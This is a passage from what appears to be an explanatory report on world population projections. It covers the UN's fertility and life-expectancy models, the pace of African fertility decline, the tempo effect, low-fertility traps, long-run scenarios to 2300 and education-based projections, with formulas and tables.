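Countries whose fertility has only just begun to fall provide the least information for the model, and their fertility is usually still high. The UN Population Division says it projects fertility in these countries mainly from the experience of other countries. More than one in ten countries still have four or more births per woman, and most of them are in sub-Saharan Africa.

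The region's share of the world's births is also growing. The study *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* puts it at 29 per cent in 2021 and forecasts 54 per cent in 2100. An error in projecting African fertility therefore affects the world total more the further ahead the projection goes.

The speed of decline makes a large difference. In the earlier example, where d is 0.6, fertility fell from five children per woman to below replacement in 35 years. If d is 0.3 and everything else is unchanged, the same decline takes 65 years. After 30 years, women are still having 3.3 children on average rather than 2.1.

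Africa's decline started late and was slow at first. Between the early 1960s and the late 1990s, fertility fell by 52 per cent in Asia and 55 per cent in Latin America but by only 15 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Bongaarts in *The End of the Fertility Transition in the Developing World*. The fertility decline then stalled partway through the transition in many parts of the region. Liu and Raftery (2020), in *How Do Education and Family Planning Accelerate Fertility Decline?*, mention two possible reasons for the slower African decline: people there want larger families, and schools may be of lower quality.

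These disappointments led the UN to raise its world projections. The 2010 revision already projected a slower fertility decline in Africa than demographers had expected. Two years later, the UN raised its figure for 2050 from 9.3 to 9.6 billion, and the Population Reference Bureau cited higher fertility in recent surveys, particularly in Africa, as a major reason. In 2015, the UN issued its first official probabilistic projections, which put the population in 2100 at 11.2 billion. Liu and Raftery (2018), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*, attribute the increase mainly to slow fertility declines in high-fertility countries, which experts setting targets by hand had not fully allowed for.

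The more recent evidence instead suggests a faster decline. Fertility fell slightly faster than expected in parts of the region over the decade to 2024. Historically, declines that began later have also been steeper. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, found this pattern, even after allowing for income, by fitting straight lines to the decline in each country's birth rate. Their line for Great Britain, where the decline began in 1884, falls by 0.36 births per 1,000 people a year, compared with 0.58 for Brazil (from 1956), 0.51 for Liberia (from 1990) and 0.69 for Ethiopia (from 1994).

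This is reasonable evidence that a decline in Africa can be fast, but weaker evidence on whether declines have sped up in the last few years, because a single line through three decades averages over any stall or acceleration. The birth rate per 1,000 people is also a rougher measure than the total fertility rate, because it depends on a country's age structure. Declines that began after 1990 and have already finished took only about ten years on average, but that average is almost useless for predicting how long the others will take, since only very quick declines could have finished by now. The slopes are better evidence because they include countries still partway through their declines.

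If later declines are faster, the UN's model may project too slow a decline for Africa. Its curve depends on the level of fertility and not on the date, so its starting guess for the pace of decline in a country now at five children per woman comes partly from countries that were at five in the 1960s or 1970s. But if Africans want larger families than Asians or Latin Americans did at the same stage, the same starting guess would make the projected decline too fast. A longer record for each African country will reduce the problem in either case.

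About 120 of the world's 200 or so countries lack long-established, reliable birth registration, according to Liu and Raftery's 2018 paper, and depend on surveys and censuses instead. Some of the best surveys have greatly underestimated fertility in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, sometimes because they missed recent births. Such an underestimate makes fertility appear to plunge, and when a better survey follows, the decline appears to stall. A single surprising survey is therefore weak evidence of a plunge or a stall. Since 2022 the UN has included uncertainty about past fertility in its model, which helps keep one survey from moving a projection too far.

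African fertility seems likely to fall somewhat faster than the UN expected in 2015. How much faster is far less clear, and a difference of a few tenths of a child per woman in each five-year period is enough to move the date of replacement fertility by decades.

### What the model leaves out

A country's projected fertility depends only on past fertility in that country and in others. Neither formula includes schooling, contraception, income or government policy.

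The developers left the causes out partly because demographers disagree about them. Alkema and colleagues note that researchers broadly agree on the three phases, so the phases can be modeled without choosing between explanations. *Probabilistic projection of subnational total fertility rates* describes the model as compatible with almost every version of transition theory.

The effect of policy shows how hard it is to identify the causes of falling fertility. At the 2002 meeting, Steven Sinding reported on an attempt to show that fertility fell faster in countries with strong political will and substantial foreign aid for family planning, but the results were not statistically significant. Sinding thought this was because the measures were inadequate and other factors had hidden the effect, and he did not conclude that policy was useless.

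Projecting fertility from schooling or income is also difficult in practice, because a demographer first has to project schooling or income. Raftery and colleagues raise this problem with a model of death rates that uses such causes. They say the data are unreliable or missing in many countries, and the causes are hard to predict more than a few decades ahead. The argument seems at least as strong for fertility, where the UN needs figures to 2100 for every country.

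The projections leave out the causes of falling fertility but still reflect their usual influence, because the curve is fitted to past declines that happened while schooling and contraception were spreading. The UN Population Division accepts that its projections assume the conditions behind those declines will continue. Fertility may fall below the medium variant if girls' education and access to contraception improve faster than before. The medium variant may be too low if the uptake of contraception slows, or if people go on wanting early marriage and large families.

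Liu and Raftery's 2020 study suggests that education and family planning, which the UN model omits, help explain changes in fertility that the model doesn't predict. The study compared actual falls in fertility in 121 countries with those predicted by a UN-style model. Fertility fell faster than predicted when more women completed lower secondary school and when more couples used modern contraception, with contraception having a much larger effect. Both effects were smaller in sub-Saharan Africa but still present.

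The UN's model can respond to such changes only after they have altered the number of births. If a government closed its family planning clinics tomorrow, the projection for that country would stay the same until the extra births appeared in a survey or a register and the UN published its next revision.

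## What happens once fertility is below replacement

In the UN's medium variant, the world's population is almost level at the end of this century. It would not stay level for centuries unless fertility rose to the replacement rate, because the UN expects it to be below that rate by then.

### Why a plateau needs replacement fertility

Suppose 60 million girls are born in a year and women average R surviving daughters each. About a generation later, 60 × R million girls are born, then 60 × R² million, and so on. Births keep shrinking if R is below one and growing if it is above one. If life expectancy is steady, the population eventually changes at the same rate as births, so it can stay level only if R is exactly one, which is replacement fertility.

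Population momentum and longer lives can each hide the effect of below-replacement fertility for several decades. If life expectancy rose from 80 to 100 years, the population would eventually be 25 per cent larger than otherwise, because each person would be alive for 25 per cent longer. This gain would happen only once, and at a fertility rate of 1.5 it would offset about twenty years of decline.

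If replacement fertility is 2.1 and a generation lasts 30 years, the population after t years is approximately

P(t) = P(0) × (TFR / 2.1)^(t/30)

Starting from 10 billion people, lasting rates at or below replacement give these results:

| Lasting fertility rate | Each generation relative to the last | Population after 200 years | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 100% | 10 billion | never |
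| 2.0 | 95% | 7.2 billion | about 430 years |
| 1.75 | 83% | 3.0 billion | 114 years |
| 1.5 | 71% | 1.1 billion | 62 years |

The UN once projected that world population would level off. When the world had 6.4 billion people, the UN Population Division projected a population of 9 billion in 2300, according to UN News' *World population in 2300 could stabilize at 9 billion, UN estimates*. The projection assumed that women in every country would have about two children each. Assuming a quarter of a child fewer per woman gave 2.3 billion, and assuming a quarter of a child more gave 36.4 billion.

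### Projections beyond 2100

Samir KC's projections, which IIASA reported in November 2026, extend four of the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways from 2100 to 2300. In each scenario, countries and educational groups gradually converge on a common fertility level and life expectancy. That fertility level is 1.75 in SSP2, the central scenario, and differs in the others. KC left out SSP4 because it describes lasting inequality, which is inconsistent with convergence.

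In SSP2, the population falls by only 2.4 per cent between its peak and 2100, then to about 4.2 billion by 2300. The simple formula gives 3 billion from roughly the same starting point. KC's figure is probably higher because people live longer and because the populations of 23 countries, with 28 per cent of the world's people, have yet to peak in 2100.

The other scenarios differ widely by 2300. The population is then about 1 billion in SSP1, a scenario of sustainable development, and in SSP5, but more than 15 billion in SSP3, the high-fertility scenario, in which 169 of the 200 countries peak after 2100. The largest total is 1.6 times the smallest in 2100 and 16 times the smallest in 2300. A fertility difference as small as 2.1 versus 1.5 children per woman can widen the ratio between two populations tenfold in 200 years. KC (2026) points out in *Humanity after the peak*, a preprint with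 the same central result, that even 1 billion people is not extinction.

Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, also calculated what a later recovery in fertility would do. They followed the UN's 2022 projection, without migration, as far as 2100. After that they moved each country's birth rates by 3 per cent every five years towards a chosen level and let life expectancy rise to 100. Two of their scenarios without a recovery are:

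| Long-run fertility level | World falls below 1 billion | World falls below 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, as in East Asia | 2340 | 2380 |
| 1.5, as in Europe | 2400 | 2470 |

With fertility at 1.5 children per woman, the last halving of the population takes 70 years, close to the 62 years given by the simple formula. The population reaches the first billion-person threshold much later than the formula implies, because fertility takes decades to fall to 1.5 everywhere and because people living to 100 keep the population larger. With fertility at 1.2, the population would halve in 40 years, about as fast as it doubled in the mid-twentieth century. There would eventually be 150 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019.

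In the recovery scenarios, fertility rises to replacement from a set year and stays there. If the rise starts in 2125, the population settles at about 8 billion. If it starts in 2175, the population settles at 2 to 4 billion in the scenarios with low fertility before the rise. If fertility is 1.66 beforehand, delaying the rise by 30 years makes the final population 19 per cent smaller. Replacement fertility only keeps a population at the size it has reached, so returning to 10 billion would take fertility above replacement.

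Spears and colleagues offer these as conditional calculations and say that no formal method could predict what people would do once the world's population was small. One reason to care about such distant results, raised in *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023), is that a small population might not survive a threat that a larger one could.

### The tempo effect

Whether fertility will recover depends partly on why today's rates are low. The total fertility rate falls if women have fewer children, but it also falls temporarily if they have the same number at older ages. Demographers call this temporary fall the tempo effect.

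In a hypothetical country, 1,000 women reach childbearing age each year and each has two children, at an average age of 28. There are 2,000 births a year, and the total fertility rate is 2. Over twelve years, women gradually postpone having children until the average age at birth is 30. The 20,000 births that would have occurred in ten years are spread over those twelve, so there are about 1,667 a year and the total fertility rate falls to 1.67. The rate returns to 2 once the average age stops rising, although every woman had two children throughout.

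In general,

TFR ≈ completed family size × (1 − yearly rise in the average age at birth)

The average age in the example rises by two years over twelve, or 0.167 years per year, which gives 2 × 0.833 = 1.67.

The formula also limits how much postponement can explain. If the average age at childbearing rises by a year and a half per decade, the total fertility rate is 15 per cent below completed family size. South Korea's rate was 0.72 in 2023. For postponement alone to account for the gap between that and replacement, the average age would have to be rising by nearly seven years per decade, which could not go on for long.

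Completed family size, the number of children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their childbearing years, is not distorted by the tempo effect. In *New Cohort Fertility Forecasts for the Developed World* (2012), Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng estimated it for 37 developed countries and concluded that the fall in yearly rates was largely due to later childbearing. This gave some grounds for optimism, although women born in 1975 were still expected to have an average of about 1.8 children, 14 per cent below replacement.

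Newer evidence is less encouraging. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that completed family size has also fallen and has not rebounded where it became low. According to figures quoted in an economics blog post, *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), completed family size has dropped below 1.9 children in 24 countries in the Human Fertility Database, and no later generation of women in those countries has averaged 2.1.

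These 24 countries are weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would be, because they are mostly rich and went through similar social changes at about the same time. Completed family size also takes a long time to observe, since a woman born in 1990 may still have children in the 2030s. The record covers only a few decades of low fertility, so we can't infer much from it about the twenty-second century, but it does make a general return to replacement in the next few decades look unlikely.

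Most of the decline came from smaller families among women who had children. In the database's countries, childlessness accounted for 37 per cent of the fall in fertility between women born in 1956 and those born in 1976. In India, it explained only 9 per cent of the differences in fertility between districts. So even successful efforts to help more people have a first child would probably not be enough to restore replacement fertility.

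### Recoveries in yearly rates

Yearly fertility rates have recovered several times, but so far only partially or temporarily. In the European Union, the total fertility rate rose from about 1.4 in the early 2000s to nearly 1.6 around 2010, and many demographers thought the lowest rates had passed. By 2023 it was below 1.4 again. Sweden's rate rose from 1.5 in 1999 to almost 2.0 in 2010, then fell to about 1.4. The blog post *Are 40-Year-Old Women About to Start Having Tons of Kids?* recounts that the US rate was close to 2.1 in the mid-2000s, before the Great Recession, and has not returned to that level.

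A slowdown in the postponement of births would produce a rise in fertility rates like Europe's without any change in family size. Such a rise can still move a country into Phase III of the UN's model. The UN estimates long-run fertility levels from the countries in that phase, so its sample is selected for countries where fertility has risen. The estimate also includes later falls in these countries, which reduces the bias but may not remove it.

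The most striking current recovery is in South Korea, where the total fertility rate rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*. Births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981, and the third-quarter fertility rate was 0.90, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). South Korea's statistics ministry credits more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes to having children.

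The larger population in their thirties explains little of the rise in births. Third-quarter births rose by 12 per cent, while the total fertility rate, which already allows for the number of women at each age, rose by 11 per cent. It is less clear whether women will end up with more children. Women in their thirties led the increase, and first children made up a larger share of births, according to the Korean news report *1~9월 출생아 14.3% 늘어 역대 최대…서울·경기 주도* (김, 2026). The average mother was already 33.8 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). Couples having children they had put off would produce this pattern, but a shift to larger families would look much the same at this stage.

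Marriages may give an early sign of where South Korea's fertility rate is heading, but the recent figures are mixed. Marriages fell by 11.7 per cent in September, which the ministry attributes to a holiday and to couples waiting for a subsidy that starts in 2027, but were still up 3.4 per cent over the first nine months. Even if the fertility rate stays at 0.9, each generation will be less than half the size of the one before.

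China's fertility rate is still falling. Births dropped from 9.54 million in 2024, a Year of the Dragon, which is considered lucky for births, to 7.92 million in 2025, when the total fertility rate was an estimated 0.96, according to Asia Society's *China 5*. BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) reports 14.7 million births in 2019. The drop came even though the government had begun paying parents cash subsidies, according to Fortune's *China birth rate hits lowest since 1949 in blow to baby drive* (2026). Comparing 2025 with a Dragon year exaggerates the trend, but the 46 per cent fall since 2019 is too large to be explained by the zodiac.

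Low fertility has spread well beyond the rich countries of Europe and East Asia. Much of Latin America is now below replacement, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *Beyond the Headlines*. Brazil's fertility rate was about 1.6 births per woman in its 2022 census, and Chile's was close to 1.0 in 2024.

Governments have been more successful at lowering fertility than at raising it. According to research described in the same economics blog post, China's "Later, Longer, Fewer" campaign in the 1970s reduced the total fertility rate by almost one child per woman, mostly through smaller families rather than later births. In 1966 Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost unobtainable. Its yearly fertility rate rose briefly, but women's completed family size did not change. Geruso and Spears find no policy that has brought a low birth rate back to replacement and kept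 it there.

### The low-fertility trap

In 2006 the demographers Wolfgang Lutz, Vegard Skirbekk and Maria Rita Testa proposed that low fertility might perpetuate itself, an idea known as the low-fertility trap. They described three ways this could happen. Fewer births now mean fewer mothers later. Children who grow up among small families may want small families themselves. An ageing population may leave young adults with incomes below what they grew up expecting, so that they delay having children or have fewer.

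The first is momentum, which nobody disputes, but it reduces the number of births rather than the number per woman. Only the other two could keep the total fertility rate low.

There is some evidence for the change in family ideals. In parts of China, many people now say that one child is ideal, and fertility there has been as low as 0.6 to 0.8. The lack of any return to replacement also fits the hypothesis, but lasting outside causes, such as expensive housing or long working hours, could explain it equally well without low fertility reinforcing itself. The difference matters for projections because in a trap, fertility might stay low even if those outside causes changed.

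The strict version of the low-fertility trap hypothesis says that a country that has spent long enough below about 1.5 births per woman cannot get back above that level. Germany's experience counts against this, because its fertility had been below 1.5 for most of the time since the mid-1970s but reached about 1.6 in 2016. It was back near 1.35 by 2023, however, so the rise is weak evidence of an escape. South Korea's rise from 0.72 also suggests that very low rates can increase, but it does not yet show whether a country can climb back above 1.5. A weaker version of the hypothesis, that low fertility makes a full recovery harder, is compatible with both cases but much more difficult to test.

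### Will high-fertility families restore growth?

Another argument leads to the opposite conclusion. People with many children contribute more to the next generation than people with few. If the children tend to resemble their parents in this respect, average fertility should eventually rise. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put this idea into the UN's model. They kept the UN's method for the decline but replaced the drift towards a long-run level with

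f(t+1) = f(t) + (h²/g) × (θ(t) − f(t))

plus a random deviation. Here f is the total fertility rate, h² is the heritability of fertility (the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences), g is the number of five-year steps in a generation, and θ is the average family size from the children's point of view.

θ is always larger than f if families differ in size. Take three women with no children, two children and four children. They average two each. But four of the six children grow up in a family of four and the other two in a family of two, so the average child comes from a family of 3.3.

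Twin and family studies of modern populations mostly put heritability between 0.2 and 0.4. Collins and Page used 0.3, with six five-year steps to a generation. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for random counts, in which θ equals f + 1. Under these assumptions, the equation gives a rise in fertility of 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05 children every five years, whatever its present level.

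This brings Europe's fertility rate to 2.46 by the end of the century, compared with 1.83 in the UN-style model. The world's rate is 2.21 rather than 1.82, and its population in 2100 is 12.4 billion and still growing, rather than 11.3 billion.

The rule fits the record poorly, because it implies a rise of 0.3 children per woman each generation in every country that has completed its fertility decline, whereas rates in developed countries have generally been flat or falling for half a century. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues make this objection in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022). Selection could still be pushing fertility up while cultural change outweighs it, as Collins and Page allow. But the implied effect of selection, 0.05 children per woman every five years, is small compared with Sweden's decline of more than half a child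 per woman in under fifteen years.

Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. In one Danish sample of people born in 1968–69, the 8.8 per cent with four or more siblings had 15.1 per cent of the group's births by the end of 1994. The group was then only about 26, so part of the difference may be due to people from large families having children earlier rather than having more.

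Arenberg and colleagues' main point is more general. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have F surviving daughters each, and a share p of those daughters keep the group's fertility while the rest adopt lower fertility. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only if

p × F > 1

With replacement at 2.1, a group averaging three children per woman has F = 1.43 and must keep 70 per cent of its daughters to maintain its size. A group averaging six must keep only 35 per cent. So neither fertility above 2.1 nor a strong resemblance between mothers and daughters is enough for a group to grow.

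They also give an example in which people move between the groups in both directions. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, 80 per cent of whom stay in the high-fertility group, while low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom switch to high fertility. The whole population shrinks by about 1 per cent per generation. But this result depends heavily on the very low figure of 0.33. If low-fertility women had 0.7 daughters, or about 1.4 children, the population would grow by about 4 per cent per generation.

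Their evidence on actual groups is more persuasive than the example. In all but two of 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60 per cent of the world's births, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by age 30 than women born in the early 1950s. The number also fell in each of 16 groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, education and rural or urban residence. In the United States, completed family size fell by about 20 per cent between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, among both the religious and the non-religious. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019. Both F and p therefore seem to be declining in many of the groups that would have to restore growth.

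These averages could still hide small groups that easily meet the condition. Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa model how fertility is passed on culturally. They find that religious communities with high fertility and high retention become a larger share of the population until the total population grows, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026). A small community would take a long time to have this effect. A group of one million people that doubled every 30 years would have fewer than 6 million members by 2100, about 100 million after 200 years and about 10 billion after 400.

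High-fertility groups of this size therefore make almost no difference to a projection for 2100. They could determine the world's population a few centuries later if their birth rates stayed high and their children stayed in the group for more than a dozen generations. This cannot happen in KC's scenarios or those of Spears and colleagues, which assume that every country converges on the same fertility level.

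## How future death rates are projected

In the UN's model for life expectancy, as in its model for falling fertility, the change expected over the next year depends on the level already reached. Life expectancy rises slowly at first, then fast as clean water, vaccines and better nutrition save many children. It slows again once most deaths happen in old age, because saving an 85-year-old adds only a few years of life, while saving a baby can add 80.

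### The life-expectancy model

For women, life expectancy e in the next year is

e(t+1) = e(t) + g(e(t)) + ε(t)

where g is the expected gain and ε(t) is a random deviation. In the 2008 revision, analysts still chose g for each country from five ready-made curves, as Raftery and colleagues describe. The UN now estimates it with a Bayesian hierarchical model, as it does for fertility. The gain is again a double logistic function:

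```
               k                       k - z
g(e) = -------------------  -  -------------------
       1 + 9^(-2(e-L)/Δ2)      1 + 9^(-2(e-H)/Δ4)

L = Δ1 + Δ2/2
H = Δ1 + Δ2 + Δ3 + Δ4/2
```

Here k is the largest possible yearly gain in life expectancy, and z is the gain that remains when life expectancy is very high. Once life expectancy reaches Δ1, the gain rises over the next Δ2 years of life expectancy, stays near k for another Δ3 years, and then falls towards z over Δ4 years.

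Take Nigeria, where women's life expectancy is about 55. The UN Population Division thought the model's default projection for Nigeria was too high, so it capped k at 0.35 and z at 0.12. Suppose these caps are the true values, and the four bands are 13, 41, 13.5 and 20 years wide. Then L is 33.5 and H is 77.5. The first term is 0.318 and the second is 0.002, so women gain 0.32 years, or nearly four months, and their life expectancy rises to 55.3. The same curve gives these gains at other levels:

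| Women's life expectancy | Expected gain in one year |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0.27 |
| 55 | 0.32 |
| 65 | 0.32 |
| 75 | 0.26 |
| 85 | 0.16 |
| 95 | 0.12 |

The UN projects men's life expectancy with a second model, which projects the gap between the sexes from its present size and from women's life expectancy. If women's life expectancy in Nigeria is 55.3 years and the model gives a gap of one year, men's is 54.3. The gap tends to widen until women's life expectancy reaches about 75, and then to narrow. Once women's life expectancy passes 86, roughly the highest level any country has reached, the UN holds the gap steady apart from random variation, because there is little evidence about how it changes at higher levels.

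The UN simulates 10,000 such paths for each country and uses their mean in the medium variant. Analysts also use judgement to adjust some projections. They lowered those for 56 countries, including Nigeria, and raised those for 24, including Japan, mostly by reference to the leading countries in the same region.

The gain never falls to zero, so the model has no upper limit on life expectancy. Projections for the late twenty-first century depend mainly on z, the long-run gain, and demographers disagree about how large it should be.

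### The dispute over limits

In 2002 Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest at the time had risen by about three months a year from 1840 to 2000, or 40 years in all. Forecasters had repeatedly proposed limits that life expectancy then exceeded. According to *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy*, Jacques Vallin and France Meslé later argued that this trend was made up of several segments with different slopes, each corresponding to a different change in health. On their account, progress slowed after life expectancy in the leading countries passed 75 years in the 1960s.

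The UN has moved towards the slower figure. The early version of its model allowed long-run gains in life expectancy of up to 2.3 years per decade, a limit that Raftery and colleagues took from Oeppen and Vaupel's line. The 2024 revision uses about 1.25 years per decade. Because average lifespan cannot rise faster than maximum lifespan for ever, the UN Population Division bases this figure on the highest recorded age at death among women in countries such as Sweden and Norway, which has risen at about that rate since around 1970.

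In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that even modest gains in life expectancy were becoming harder to achieve. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, they used death records from Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and found that gains had slowed since 1990. They think it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men will survive to 100 unless medicine can slow ageing itself, according to the abstract quoted in Farrelly (2024), *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*.

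*Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) reports that the study, which covers 1990 to 2019, also found no change in maximum lifespan. This casts some doubt on the UN's long-run gain, which depends on a rising maximum. But the oldest age at death depends on very few people, so a few decades without a new record are weak evidence that the maximum has stopped rising.

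The following year, *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) supported the slowdown using a different measure. It estimated how long people born in each year will actually live, on average, in 23 rich countries. In the leading country, this average rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For those born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and no birth year reached an average of 100. The UN's 2024 projection implies a gain of 0.23 years per birth year.

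Andrade and colleagues used five of these methods to forecast the lifespans of people born from 1919 to 1938, and several forecasts were too low. The errors were 13 to 79 per cent as large as the shortfall now forecast for the leading country, so similar errors could explain much of the shortfall for the worst method but very little for the best. Stronger evidence for the slowdown is that much of it has already happened. In Switzerland, 70 per cent of the slowdown comes from ages under 20, where death rates are now so low that they have little room to fall. Even if death rates at later ages improved twice as fast as forecast, the gains would still be well below the earlier rate.

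Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, give some grounds for optimism. They followed 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. The table shows women's average gain in days per year:

| Regions | 1992–99 | 2000–09 | 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest life expectancy | 56 | 45 | 48 |
| Top tenth | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| All regions | 72 | 68 | 40 |
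| Bottom tenth | 94 | 75 | 39 |

Gains in life expectancy more than halved in the bottom tenth of regions but held up fairly well at the top. Bonnet and colleagues link the slowdown to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which became more common in large parts of Germany and France. The slowdown doesn't look like a biological limit, since people of the same ages were doing better in other regions.

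But even the leading regions were gaining only 48 days of life expectancy a year, about half of Oeppen and Vaupel's three months and very close to the UN's 46 days. The recent data are therefore much stronger evidence against a return to the old pace than for a fixed limit on life expectancy. The UN's long-run assumption seems reasonable, though perhaps slightly optimistic for countries that are falling behind.

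### HIV/AIDS and COVID-19

HIV/AIDS did not fit the UN's usual method because it kills mainly adults of childbearing age, whereas death rates are normally highest among infants and old people. Raftery and colleagues excluded 38 countries with widespread epidemics from their early probabilistic projections. Ševčíková and colleagues explain that for the first official probabilistic projections, in 2014, the UN shifted each affected country's simulated paths to match a separate projection that accounted for the disease.

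The current model includes HIV directly for 60 countries where at least 1 per cent of adult men or women have ever been infected. The UN Population Division assumes that the share of people infected will fall by about nine-tenths between 2023 and 2100, and that treatment will reach 90 or 95 per cent of infected adults by 2050. In Eswatini, 35 per cent of women and 17 per cent of men aged 15 to 49 had HIV in 2022, so the projected life expectancy there would be far too high if treatment failed.

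AIDS has killed a little over 40 million people, according to UNAIDS, the UN programme on the disease. That is about half of 1 per cent of the present world population. Many died before they had finished having children, so the epidemic has reduced the world total by more than the deaths alone, but probably by no more than about 1 per cent.

COVID-19 caused an estimated 18.5 million deaths, equal to about three months of world population growth. It struck much more suddenly than HIV, but most of the people it killed were past childbearing age, so their deaths prevented few births. The UN excluded the pandemic years when fitting its model and assumed that life expectancy would return to its earlier path in 2024. The pandemic therefore lowers the projection's starting population but barely changes projected death rates, and it has a negligible effect on the projected population in 2100.

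### How much death rates matter

Fertility affects the world total much more than mortality does, and the difference grows with time. By comparing scenarios with and without further falls in death rates, the UN Population Division attributes 19 per cent of population growth up to 2054 to longer lives. That is about 320 million people, from a 4.1-year rise in life expectancy. The UN's high-fertility scenario adds half a child per woman in stages over ten years. The full increase would add some 30 million births a year, and there would be roughly 750 million more people by 2054.

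By 2100 the extra births have compounded. The rough calculation in the table starts from the UN's medium projection of 10.2 billion. It assumes that women would otherwise average two children, that a generation lasts 30 years and that the whole change in fertility happens at once.

| People alive in 2100, by year of birth | Medium, billions | Half a child more | Half a child fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
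| Before 2026 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2026–2055 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 2056–2085 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| 2086–2100 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 10.2 | 14.8 | 6.8 |

If women have half a child more on average, the first generation is 25 per cent larger, the second 56 per cent larger and the third nearly twice as large. Because the UN introduces the change gradually, both totals would be somewhat closer to the medium variant.

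Extra years of life in old age increase the population, but unlike extra births, they don't multiply over generations. Each additional year of life expectancy adds roughly one year's births to the population, about 130 million people. If life expectancy were five years higher or lower than projected, for long enough to have its full effect, the 2100 total would change by about 650 million, or 6 per cent. A difference of half a child per woman would change it by 3.4 to 4.6 billion, five to seven times as much.

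An error of five years in life expectancy and an error of half a child per woman in fertility may not be equally likely. Life expectancy takes 40 years to rise by five years at the UN's long-run pace, but a fertility error of half a child across the whole world for most of a century would also be large. Even an error of a quarter of a child would change the total population by about 2 billion, three times the effect of the five-year error in life expectancy.

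A woman who survives a heart attack at 70 will have no more children, so her survival adds one person to the population until she dies, perhaps 15 years later. A girl who survives measles at age two may have children and grandchildren, so preventing her death can affect the population for as long as a birth does.

The effect of falling death rates on population can therefore compound where many children still die. If the share of girls who survive to childbearing age rises from 80 to 98 per cent, the number of surviving daughters rises by 22 per cent, the same as if fertility had risen from 4 to 4.9 children per woman. Parents usually respond by having fewer children, which offsets much of this increase. In rich countries nearly all girls already survive to childbearing age, so lower death rates can add almost no future mothers. The same will be true of more of the world as deaths move to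 later ages. The UN Population Division expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at 80 or older, compared with 17 per cent in 1995.

### Risks outside the record

The UN's life expectancy model is based on data since 1950, a period that includes neither the 1918 influenza pandemic nor the world wars. From 1950 to 2023, wars, famines, natural disasters and epidemics other than HIV killed about 66 million people by the UN Population Division's count, half the number of babies born in 2025.

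A far deadlier pandemic could affect future population much more, depending on whom it killed. If it killed 10 per cent of people at every age, about 830 million would die, and later generations would also be about 10 per cent smaller unless birth rates changed, so the population in 2100 would be about a billion lower. If the same number of deaths occurred only among people over 60, the population in 2100 would hardly change, since nearly all of them would have died by then anyway.

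People could instead come to live much longer. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) rejects the view that medicine could lengthen human life by only about 30 per cent, and argues that a modest success could lead to much larger ones. In the impossible case that nobody died after 2050, births of around 125 million a year would raise the population from 9.7 billion to about 16 billion by 2100. That is only about a billion more than the rough total if women had, on average, half a child more.

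The UN's medium variant includes neither event, and its simulated paths give them almost no weight. The random variation in those paths reflects ordinary ups and downs since 1950, excluding the COVID-19 years. The long-run gain in women's life expectancy is also capped at about 0.13 years per year. The projections beyond 2100 by Spears and colleagues let life expectancy reach 100, but by gradually continuing past progress rather than through a medical breakthrough.

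## Why research groups reach different peaks

Research groups mostly agree on how to calculate a future population from birth, death and migration rates. Our World in Data's *Population tool* describes a simplified cohort-component model. When run with the UN's assumptions, the model came within 5 per cent of the UN's projected population for 2100 in almost 80 per cent of countries and territories, and within 10 per cent in 90 per cent of them. Central projections of the world's population in 2100 range from about 7 billion to more than 10 billion, so the disagreement must come mainly from the assumed rates, above all fertility.

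### Projecting by education

IIASA and the Wittgenstein Centre divide each country's population by level of education because women with more schooling have fewer children on average. IIASA's latest projections use six levels in 200 countries. Each level has its own birth rates, and young people move up through the levels as they age.

Suppose half of a country's women have little schooling and average six children, while the other half have finished secondary school and average three. The overall average is 4.5. If the share with secondary education rises to 80 per cent, the overall average falls to 3.6, even though the average within each group has not changed.

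Education data help to project fertility over the next few decades. A woman who will be 30 in 2045 is 11 now, and current school enrolment is a good guide to how educated she will be. As of 2020, the Wittgenstein Centre projected a much faster fall in African fertility than the UN did, partly because it used education data.

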